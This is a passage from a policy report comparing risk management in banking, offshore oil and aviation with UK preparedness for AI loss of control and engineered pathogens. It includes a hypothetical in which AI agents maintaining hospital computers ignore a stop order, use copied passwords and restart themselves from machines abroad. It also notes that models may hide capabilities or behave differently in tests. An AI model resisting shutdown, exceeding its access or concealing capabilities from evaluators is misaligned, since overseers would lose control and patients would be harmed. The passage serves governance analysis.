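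A Chief Risk Officer may even do harm. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), a study of the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010, the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that banks bought more of the newest and riskiest derivatives after appointing a Chief Risk Officer. They suggest two reasons. Risk managers had lost influence in the boom of the 1990s and begun to present themselves as able to raise profits for a given level of risk, so they already favoured derivatives when they took the job. Traders also policed themselves less once a senior person was responsible for risk. At JP Morgan, credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a Chief Risk Officer, and 2008, according to figures from the University of Toronto.

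Growth at one bank during a boom is weak evidence, and Pernell herself finds it puzzling that many Canadian banks also appointed Chief Risk Officers but avoided most of the trouble. Still, the second mechanism should worry anyone designing a government post, because ministers might relax in the same way as the traders.

### False comfort in British banks

British taxpayers paid out as much as £133 billion in cash to rescue banks after 2007. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the three lines of defence model, which banks had adopted with regulators' encouragement, had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Some banks that got into serious trouble had arrangements that looked close to best practice on paper.

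The Commission thought the lines had become blurred, as they do when compliance staff help design a product they will later have to check.

Risk staff also had too little status to challenge colleagues who brought in revenue. HBOS, one of the banks that needed rescuing, dismissed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, in 2004, after he had warned that its sales culture was out of control. His successor came from the sales side and had no background in risk management. HBOS denied that it had punished Moore for his warnings, and an investigation by its auditor, KPMG, supported the bank. The loans that later caused HBOS to fail were mostly corporate, outside the area Moore had complained about. Even so, his dismissal probably discouraged other risk staff from speaking up.

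The third problem was box-ticking, in which staff follow a process without exercising judgement. Banks sold huge numbers of customers payment protection insurance, meant to cover loan repayments if they fell ill or lost their jobs. Many of these customers did not need the insurance or could not claim on it. According to the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, senior executives kept to their own reading of the detailed rules while ignoring the duty to treat customers fairly.

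The Commission was studying failures, so it could explain how the three lines fail but not how often. To repair them, it recommended that a bank need the agreement of its non-executive directors to dismiss its Chief Risk Officer, and that the chair of the board's risk committee be personally responsible for protecting the officer's independence. It also recommended deferring bonuses for up to ten years in many cases, so that bankers would still have money at stake when a loan went bad.

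### Making senior managers personally liable

The Commission's boldest proposals were about individuals. Executives had escaped punishment by saying that they did not know what was happening, or that everyone had made the decision together. The Commission wanted each bank to assign every key responsibility to a named senior person, who would remain answerable even after delegating the work. Lord Turnbull, a member of the Commission, said in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Banking* (2013) that this would end the "Macavity defence", a reference to T. S. Eliot's cat, who is never at the scene of the crime.

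The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016. The Commission had proposed making managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect. Parliament also created a criminal offence of reckless misconduct causing a bank to fail, punishable by up to seven years in prison, but prosecutors brought no cases in its first years. Regulators have used the regime's civil powers sparingly. In 2023 they fined a former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 over his supervision of a supplier in a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

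About 95 per cent of firms surveyed in a 2020 review by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But firms have an incentive to give their regulator a favourable answer, and nobody has shown that the regime has made British banks less likely to fail.

The Commission predicted that reforms might be weakened as the economy improved and memories faded. Ten years after the regime began, the government and regulators want to halve its burden while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). In October 2026 regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people below the top level, which could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). For some senior roles, firms would notify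 the regulator of an appointment instead of seeking its approval. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* think this could let unsuitable people in. Some of the paperwork may well have been useless. But if rules written after a crisis that cost £133 billion can face cuts within ten years, rules against a catastrophe that has never happened would need stronger protection.

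### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

Offshore oil companies had their own disaster to learn from, on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988. Maintenance workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The night shift, apparently unaware of this, started the pump. Gas condensate leaked and exploded, and fire ruptured the pipelines from neighbouring platforms. The disaster killed 167 people, most of them through smoke inhalation.

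Occidental, the operator, had a written permit system through which the night shift should have learned about the valve. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that staff often did not follow it and that managers assumed it worked because they heard no complaints. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before, but Cullen thought the inspection was too superficial to test the platform's safety.

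He recommended that every operator write a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the operator has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, has reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable, and has a management system that will keep them there. Many people on Piper Alpha had waited in the accommodation block for a rescue that never came, so an operator would now have to show that its refuge could withstand fire and smoke for long enough to get people off. Under regulations made in 1992, no installation can operate unless the regulator has accepted its safety case. Inspectors used to check equipment against a list of rules, but now they look for weaknesses in the company's safety case.

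No fire or explosion on a British platform has since killed people on anything like that scale. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If such a disaster would otherwise have happened once in 25 years on average, the chance of seeing none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would still be

$$e^{-33/25} \approx 0.27,$$

or about 27 per cent. The government also made several other changes at about the same time. It required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines, gave workers elected safety representatives, and moved regulation from the Department of Energy, which was also responsible for promoting oil production, to HSE. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the safety case.

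Oil and gas leaks happen often enough to track, and operators report far fewer than they did in the 1990s. The industry set itself a target of halving leaks between 2010 and 2013, and nearly met it. Such a large reduction was still possible after two decades, which suggests that safety cases alone had not brought the risk as low as was practicable.

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson found little evidence comparing safety cases with the alternatives. She also worried about confirmation bias, since a person whose job is to argue that a platform is safe will tend to look for reasons to think so.

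In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that about 40 per cent of the hazards in the safety case were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with a record of more than 30 years was "safe anyway", and treated the work as paperwork. Offshore operators at least had to persuade an outside regulator that could refuse them permission to operate.

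### Safety management in aviation

Airlines have the best safety record of the industries considered here. Since the 2000s the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, has expected them to run safety management systems. In these systems, staff report hazards, managers assess and treat them, and the airline checks whether the treatment worked. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the worldwide risk of a passenger dying on a commercial flight in *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024).

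| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Flying was becoming safer long before anyone required a safety management system. The largest improvement came in the decade after the requirement began, which suggests the systems may have helped, but airlines were also replacing old aircraft and fitting better instruments.

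A more direct before-and-after comparison comes from the United States. In the late 1990s airlines, manufacturers, unions and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 per cent in ten years. Its members studied past accidents, estimated how many each possible measure would have prevented, and put the most effective measures first. The risk fell by 83 per cent. Much of the reduction came from equipment, such as devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit a mountain, so it is difficult to separate the effect of risk management from that of the equipment. But risk management is supposed to help decide which devices to fit first.

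The team could do this because aviation produces a great deal of data. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 the American authorities set up a national system for confidential reports. NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes. People who promptly report an unintentional breach of the rules usually escape a penalty.

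Reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the FAA already had data on more than 15,000 close encounters between planes and helicopters near that airport since October 2021.

The FAA had also hesitated to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash, in October 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix it. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and a second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days, a power they already had after the first crash.

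### Managing blame instead of danger

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations increasingly manage what he called secondary risks, the risks to their own reputation. A doctor deciding whether to operate faces a primary risk that the patient will die and a secondary risk of being blamed. Extra forms, disclaimers and second opinions reduce the secondary risk, but may do nothing for the patient. They can make things worse if people become afraid to give an honest judgement that might turn out to be wrong.

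Surgical checklists show how the same tool can reduce harm or become a form to fill in. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent when staff began using a safety checklist. Ontario then made checklists compulsory, and nearly all of its hospitals reported using them. But a 2014 study of 101 Ontario hospitals found that the death rate had fallen only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. The study compared only the three months before and the three months after checklists were introduced, and staff may have needed longer to learn to use them. Still, the results resemble those from banking, where banks with strong risk functions had lower risk but making risk functions compulsory had no measurable effect.

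Defenders of risk management reply that independent audit and incident reporting keep organizations honest. This argument is weaker for audit than for incident reporting. In his earlier book, *The Audit Society* (1997), Power argued that auditors often check whether controls exist and are documented, because that is easier than checking whether the activity itself is safe. Such audits encourage organizations to produce more paperwork. Good records are much less likely to satisfy an auditor who opens the valve or interviews the night shift without a manager present.

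Incident reporting is a better answer, because a near miss is evidence of a problem even when the documents are in order. But here too people may protect themselves, by staying silent, if reporting mistakes gets them into trouble, which is why the American system offers them protection. If a government looked for someone to blame every time a weakness was disclosed, people would soon stop disclosing them.

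### The conditions for success

"Proven best practice" describes risk management fairly well in aviation and rather poorly in banking. Airlines have frequent near misses to learn from, everyone agrees on what counts as a crash, and a regulator can ground an aircraft. Banks can measure small losses every day, but the failures that matter most come perhaps once in a generation, after years in which reckless lending looks like skill. Offshore oil is somewhere between the two, because it has many leaks to learn from but very few explosions.

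Extreme technological risks resemble aviation even less than banking does. They have near misses of a kind, such as laboratory infections and dangerous behaviour by AI models in tests. These can expose weak safeguards, but they are much less useful for estimating the probability of a catastrophe than near collisions are for estimating the probability of a crash, because nobody has seen such an incident become a catastrophe.

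Failure is also harder to measure for AI. A laboratory can test whether a pathogen has escaped through a filter, but an AI developer may not be able to rely on its tests in the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that a model might conceal dangerous capabilities from the people testing it, which a mechanical part such as a valve cannot do.

The power to stop an activity depends mainly on governments. In Britain, HSE can halt dangerous work in a laboratory or on an oil platform. No regulator has a comparable record of stopping work on frontier AI. Checks inside the companies are also limited, since few document a risk officer and, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) notes, most outside assurance covers particular models or security controls. Governments could give a regulator the power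 to stop this work by law, and could require companies and laboratories to report near misses. The 737 MAX case suggests that they should also decide in advance what evidence would oblige the regulator to use that power.

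## How does the UK manage extreme risks from AI and engineered biology?

On 20 February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say yes or no in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, that the Chronic Risks Analysis also covered it, and that loss-of-control scenarios were in a separate AI risk register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

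Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot easily regain it. To see what the British system would do, suppose a contractor uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to maintain the computers of 200 hospitals. One Saturday the agents ignore an instruction to stop. They have copied passwords, and whenever an engineer shuts one down, a copy running on rented machines abroad logs in and restarts it. Doctors can no longer open patient records.

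### Where the government records the risk

According to Jarvis, DSIT's register covers every kind of AI risk to the UK's national security, defence, economy and society. Officials have therefore recorded loss of control as a risk, which they had not done for a coronavirus pandemic on the scale of Covid-19. But the register is internal, so hospital managers cannot use it to plan and MPs cannot check whether its scenarios are severe enough.

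The public analysis is much less helpful on this point. In its entry on AI, the UK Government warns that progress could outpace safety measures, and discusses biased decisions, data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data), fraud, disinformation, job losses and an arms race between states. The closest it comes to an extreme risk is a note in a diagram of connections that frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons. The hospital manager would learn that AI might treat some patients unfairly and help hackers break in, but not that the hospital's own software might stop following instructions.

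In the 2026 register, ministers linked AI mainly to cyber attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) attributes the new entries on attacks against data infrastructure, water systems and police systems partly to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. Plans for a cyber attack would help in the hospital case, since wards need paper records whatever has disabled the computers. But officials score an attack partly by the attackers' intent, and this case has no human attackers. The agents also logged in with passwords the hospitals had given them, so defences against intruders would not have stopped them.

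### What the word "chronic" changes

Nobody has to write a reasonable worst-case scenario for a chronic risk, score it or draw up an emergency plan. Without a scenario, the health service has no official figure for how many hospitals might lose their systems at once, or for how long, so it cannot work out how many extra staff it would need. Ministers have no score to compare with those for floods and power cuts. The government has promised panels of outside experts for whole-system emergencies, so a risk that appears only on the chronic list is unlikely to get a panel.

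The slow timetable matters too. Ministers plan to publish the next Chronic Risks Analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could last until the summer of 2029, four years after the first. In the AI entry, officials report that the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months. Even at the slower rate, that would be 12 doublings between editions, or

$$2^{12} = 4{,}096$$

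times as much computing power. Growth may slow, and computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Still, a document that officials revise every four years cannot keep track of a technology changing at anything like this speed. DSIT's register could be revised more often, but outsiders would not know whether it had been.

There is a reasonable case for calling AI a chronic risk. Job losses and biased decisions build up over years, and officials have little agreed evidence on which to base an emergency scenario. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. It recommends that governments and developers begin with a shared definition.

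But a risk can be on both lists. Climate change is chronic, while the heatwaves it makes more likely are acute. Officials could leave AI on the chronic list and add an acute entry for AI agents that escape control inside an essential service. The government says its scenarios are planning aids rather than predictions, so it need not wait for researchers to agree on the most likely one. It could write several, from an incident inside one company to copies of a model spreading across several countries. That would also follow Heather Hallett's advice, after Covid-19, to stop relying on a single scenario.

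### Who owns the risk

In February 2026, DSIT was the natural owner because it kept the register. In July, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set up an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, as the Taskforce's chair, reporting directly to Burnham. The Taskforce reports to AI minister Kanishka Narayan and the Cabinet Secretary. In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) identified Ollie Ilott as the senior official in charge.

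By September, commentators were writing about DSIT in the past tense, as in Giacomelli's *After DSIT, Britain's next AI test is sovereignty* (2026). In October, a Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport was helping to plan for AI incidents. On 30 November, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

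AI therefore has far more senior attention than Ord proposed in 2021, when he suggested a three-person unit headed by an official below the senior civil service. But although a Prime Minister can order any department to act, they will not routinely check whether hospitals can disconnect their AI agents. Someone needs to be responsible for such checks, and after two reorganisations of responsibility in one year, it should be possible to look up who that is.

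The Taskforce is also responsible for transforming public services and unlocking growth, the remit ministers gave it at its launch. Resilience to AI's risks became a prominent part of its work only in the October announcements. Like the production manager at the chlorine plant, the Taskforce can reasonably own the risks of something it wants to use, as long as someone separate oversees it. But the obvious overseer, the AI Security Institute, moved into the same office.

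The institute is part of the government, and no statute guarantees it a second person to report to, whereas a bank's risk officer can also report to the board. In November 2026 it published a letter warning Prime Minister Burnham of growing risks, but it did so at his request. A future Prime Minister might prefer to keep such a letter private.

### Who tests the models

Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the institute has more than 100 technical specialists. In an earlier written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), he listed the institute's main concerns as cyber misuse, chemical and biological risks, and autonomous capabilities. Tests for autonomous capabilities are the most relevant to loss of control. They can show, for instance, whether a model can copy itself to another computer or obtain passwords it was not given.

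Few governments have anything comparable, and it gives Britain evidence that does not come from the companies alone. But the institute needs the companies' cooperation to get that evidence, whereas a factory inspector can examine equipment without high-level negotiations. Narayan told Parliament in October that the government had spent weeks working with the developers and the American government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The discussions took place at a royal gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York.

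Access to a model before release also does not fully reveal its risks. A model may behave differently during a test, as Somani and colleagues point out, and anyone can modify an open model after downloading it. In the hospital case, a good test might have shown that the model could steal passwords, but not that a contractor would give it administrator rights in 200 hospitals. The danger depends on both facts, and the contractor, the hospitals and the health department are responsible for the second.

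### Who could switch it off

The contractor would be the first to try. In August 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, advised organisations to restrict what their agents can reach, keep logs that show which system did what, and maintain an emergency shutdown. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports its advice that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly. This would deal with most misbehaving agents, but it fails in the hospital case because the means of shutting down the copies is in another country.

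People may also take time to realise what is happening, because on Saturday morning each hospital sees what looks like an ordinary computer fault. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

In an emergency, ministers would presumably meet in COBR. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to welfare includes disruption to health services, energy and communications. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate, and the measures must be proportionate. Regulations can ban activities and confiscate property, so ministers could probably order a British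 data centre to disconnect its customers. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or within a week if Parliament does not approve them.

No government has used these powers, even for Covid-19. Their main weakness for AI is that they depend on an emergency that has begun or is about to begin. Without one, ministers could not use them to inspect a developer or make a contractor prove that its shutdown works. The powers also don't cover the rented machines abroad, so ministers would have to ask the cloud company or a foreign government for help, preferably under arrangements agreed in advance.

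Several people have called for powers designed for AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank behind much of the 2021 campaign, published a paper on emergency powers in September 2025 and another on governing loss of control in February 2026. In September 2026, members of the House of Lords asked for an "AI kill switch" that would let the government shut down dangerous systems. Kelly's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (2026) gives the usual reply, that British firms would still depend on foreign technology. Ministers seemed satisfied with the existing law as recently as July, when the Cabinet Office launched a consultation on the Civil Contingencies Act. It described the Act as broadly fit for purpose and concentrated on giving regional mayors a larger role.

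A kill switch would also do harm if ministers used it by mistake, because hospitals and banks run on the same data centres. Suppose that disconnecting one region's data centres costs £200 million, that an uncontained incident would cost £20 billion, and that disconnection always works. Ministers should then act if the chance of a real incident is above

$$\frac{£200\text{ million}}{£20\text{ billion}} = 1\%.$$

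Officials would be right to act on warnings even if up to 99 in 100 turned out to be false, but a minister would probably lose office after three false alarms. This is a good reason to agree beforehand on the evidence that would justify a shutdown, and to look for less disruptive measures, such as cancelling the agents' passwords, that officials could use when the evidence is weaker. New legal powers would achieve little without that preparation.

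### The October 2026 measures

On 12 October 2026 the government acknowledged part of the gap. Narayan told Parliament that ministers were "taking the first steps" towards a plan for serious harm caused by AI agents, and that the NCSC, the AI Security Institute and the digital department were working on it together. So the hospital case still had no finished plan eight months after Jarvis confirmed that loss of control was in a risk register. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gives a sensible reason for a special plan, namely that an incident with AI agents could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments are used to.

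Some of the other measures were further along. In two pilot programmes, officials had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in 548 collections of government code across 18 departments, and they were extending the work. This helps protect against loss of control as well as hacking, because an escaped AI agent would look for the same weaknesses. The government also promised to support verification, meaning technical methods for checking a company's claims about how it built and tested a model.

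The largest changes depend on the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was designed to protect essential services from cyber attack when the UK Government (2025) introduced it on 12 November 2025. In October 2026, ministers said they would consider using the wider regime to deal with loss of control of AI and to collect reports of near misses. On 19 October they tabled an amendment on AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment aims to help understand how AI incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

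The amendment may be more powerful than that description suggests. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model, even if anybody could download the model.

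To someone worried about loss of control, those powers sound like what has been missing. Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine them, and that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, which companies may be slower to offer in a country with more rules. The objection about scrutiny is strong, because ministers tabled the clause near the end of the Bill's passage and left much of the detail to secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally only accept or reject.

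The evidence for delay is weaker. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. But Britain had no general AI law during that time, so something else must explain most of its 7 per cent. If the extra 4 points in the EU are all due to stricter rules, Britain could expect about one more release in 25 to be delayed or withheld if it adopted similar ones. That matters because defenders also need the best models, but many people would accept it in exchange for a power to inspect.

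### What the Bill would do in the hospital case

The contractor in the example would probably count as a managed service provider, a type of company that the Bill newly regulates. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the provider must notify its regulator within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC receives both. The provider has to identify the affected customers and tell them what has happened only after it has sent the full report.

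If the contractor noticed the problem on Saturday morning and did only the legal minimum, some hospitals might not hear from it until Tuesday. Most contractors would ring their customers sooner, if only because they would already be getting calls about the problem. But hospitals whose agents have not yet misbehaved need the warning most, and they have no reason to ring. Ministers could fix this in the secondary legislation by requiring contractors to immediately warn every customer that uses the same agents.

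Reports of near misses would be even more valuable. Suppose that a month earlier a filter had stopped one of the agents from copying a password. No hospital would have lost service, and the contractor might have corrected the setting and told nobody. The Bill already extends reporting to some significant incidents that compromise a system's security without disrupting it. A blocked attempt might not qualify, which is presumably why ministers are considering a separate rule. They still have to work out the details with operators and technical experts. The rule should protect people who report promptly, much as American pilots are protected.

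The Bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. The Prime Minister's Office has promised to pass the Bill.

The new rules would require a private contractor to report an escaped agent within a day, but they may not apply to government departments. Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said appeared to have been carried out with AI tools. But he offered only an amendment committing the government to review whether the rules should cover its own services.

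The October measures also do not create an independent auditor to supplement the National Audit Office's occasional studies. The AI Security Institute audits models, or does something similar, but it cannot be expected to assess the work of the office it belongs to.

### How biology acquired a plan

The same questions have better answers for engineered pathogens, though finding them took a long time and involved one false start. Britain published its first Biological Security Strategy in 2018. In December 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, a parliamentary committee on national security found that nobody was leading biological security as a whole, despite the strategy. In 2021, campaigners for better management of extreme risks were calling for a national biosecurity centre.

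The second strategy, published in June 2023, was much more like a risk management plan. It aimed to make Britain resilient by 2030 to a full range of biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Ministers organised the work under four headings (understand, prevent, detect and respond) and promised a lead minister who would report to Parliament. According to the Cabinet Office, departments were on track in July 2026 to meet all the medium-term commitments by 2028. That is the government's assessment of its own work, but somebody else could check it against the commitments and their deadline.

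The UK government is spending £1.83 billion on a Network of National Biosecurity Centres and is supporting a new pandemic strategy with around £1 billion of health protection measures. The six-person Biological Security unit in Ord's plan would cost far less, about £0.5 million a year, mostly because coordinators cost less than laboratories. Much of the building work is to replace the government's ageing animal disease laboratories at Weybridge, in Surrey. The new laboratories will be useful against an engineered pathogen, but Britain would need them anyway for bird flu and foot-and-mouth disease.

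Responsibility for biological risks is still divided. The health department leads on pandemics and the Home Office on biological attacks, but in the first week nobody may know whether an outbreak is an attack. The strategy is useful because it makes these two departments, and several others, work from one plan.

| | Loss of control of AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | AI on the chronic list | engineering biology on the chronic list, with acute entries for pandemics and attacks |
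| Owner | moved from DSIT towards the centre in 2026 | health department or Home Office, under a joint strategy |
| Plan | in preparation since October 2026 | strategy published in 2023 |
| Inspection | AI Security Institute, with companies' agreement | safety inspectors with legal powers |
| Power to stop work | general emergency powers; an AI clause is before Parliament | inspectors can halt work in a laboratory |
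| Recent money | £700 million, shared with cyber defence and public services | £1.83 billion for the biosecurity centres |

### Screening orders for DNA

Gene synthesis screening is the British measure aimed most directly at engineered pandemics. Scientists can order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Someone who wanted a dangerous virus but had no access to a laboratory that held it could try to order its genes and assemble them. To prevent this, a company can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer is a real researcher with a good reason for the order.

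Ord's plan included screening of DNA orders in 2021. The government published guidance for DNA companies and their customers in October 2024, but following it is voluntary. This matters because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppose nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random has a 90 per cent chance of picking one that will examine the order and can alert the police. If the attacker knows which supplier doesn't screen and orders from it, that chance falls to zero. That supplier also gains a customer and avoids the screening expenses that the other nine pay.

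A law requiring screening would close the gap among British suppliers and be fairer to those that already screen, but it would not apply to suppliers abroad. An attacker could also split an order between companies so that no single piece looked dangerous, or buy a benchtop machine that makes DNA. Screening is still worth having because most people who want to do harm are not expert at avoiding detection, and because it costs far less than a pandemic.

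### Why biology came first

Covid-19 explains the money and urgency behind the UK's plan for biological risks better than it explains why the plan exists, since the first strategy came out two years before the pandemic. Ministers who had lived through Covid-19 didn't need persuading that a pathogen could paralyse the country, which fits the government's habit of adding risks to the risk register after they happen.

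Biology also had a history of smaller accidents to learn from. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus leaked from a research site at Pirbright, in Surrey, probably through damaged drains, and infected cattle nearby. The government tightened its rules after these accidents. Laboratories now need permission for the most dangerous work, and those that hold certain pathogens must tell the Home Office and satisfy the police about their security. By the time people began to worry about engineered pandemics, the UK already had laboratories, inspectors and officials whose careers depended on biological safety.

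A third advantage is that preparations for an engineered pandemic pay off even if there never is one. On the government's own figures, a severe natural pandemic has a 5 to 25 per cent chance of happening within five years and could kill 840,000 people. That is between 42,000 and 210,000 expected deaths in each five-year period. Suppose the new centres cut the toll by just 1 per cent and last for 20 years. They would prevent between 1,680 and 8,400 expected deaths, for between about £1.1 million and £220,000 each:

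$$\frac{£1.83\text{ billion}}{1{,}680} \approx £1.1\text{ million}, \qquad \frac{£1.83\text{ billion}}{8{,}400} \approx £220{,}000.$$

The 1 per cent is a guess, and the calculation leaves out running costs. Even so, a Treasury official could approve the centres without believing that anyone will ever engineer a pathogen. Nobody can do a similar calculation for loss of control of AI, partly because the evidence is poor and partly because the government has published no scenario with a death toll and a probability.

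Politics probably also contributed. Ministers want growth from both engineering biology and AI. No company profits from making a pandemic more likely, but ministers are courting the companies whose frontier AI might escape control, seeking investment and early access to their models.

The UK's preparation for AI risks is ahead in one respect, because the government set up the AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) in 2023, before any AI disaster had occurred. The institute also works on biological risks, since a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would weaken the other biosecurity safeguards. It is good evidence that a government can prepare for something unprecedented if the cost is modest and the subject is attracting public attention.

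Recent funding for AI has followed the approach that worked for biology. In the 2026 Budget, the government put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. Better cyber defences, like better disease laboratories, are useful every day, and they will also limit the damage that an escaped AI agent could do. This makes them easier to fund than measures that matter only in the extreme case. In both fields, the government made those measures voluntary at first, asking DNA companies to screen their orders and AI companies to provide their models for testing.

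## How do the standards reach the companies that build AI?

The government's plans for AI depend heavily on decisions that a few companies make before they release a model. In an emergency a minister might be able to disconnect a data centre, but the developer decides how thoroughly to test a model, what counts as too dangerous and who can stop a release. Standards bodies have published advice on these decisions since 2023, and developers have written their own rules. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that make some of this compulsory.

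### Voluntary standards

The American standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under it, a company sets policies and responsibilities (govern), works out what a system is for and whom it could hurt (map), tests the system (measure) and decides which risks to treat first (manage). *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) matches the last three to the identification, analysis and treatment steps that older industries use.

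The developer of a general-purpose model cannot map its uses as precisely as a hospital buying a program to read X-rays can. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024, but it is also voluntary, and NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts the ISO 31000 process to AI and is only guidance. Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been. The auditor checks, for example, whether the company assigns responsibilities and assesses the effects of its systems, but the company can pass without showing that its next model could not help someone make a pathogen.

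### Companies' own safety frameworks

A safety framework is a frontier AI company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many other developers promised to write one. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, twelve companies had written one by late 2025, but six that had promised to, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not.

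Most frameworks use if-then rules, which require a company to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model reaches a certain capability. Campos and colleagues want companies to derive these rules from a stated risk tolerance, their term for an acceptance criterion. The company picks a measurable sign of danger, such as an AI model's success rate on a test, and a measurable sign of protection, such as the share of harmful requests that its safeguards block. A model of how the harm would happen connects the two.

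Suppose that 400 people a year try to use a model for a certain crime, that the model would enable a fraction *k* of them to succeed if it had no safeguards, and that the safeguards stop a fraction *c* of the attempts. If the company will tolerate one success a year, it needs

$$400 \times k \times (1-c) \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \ge 1 - \frac{1}{400k}.$$

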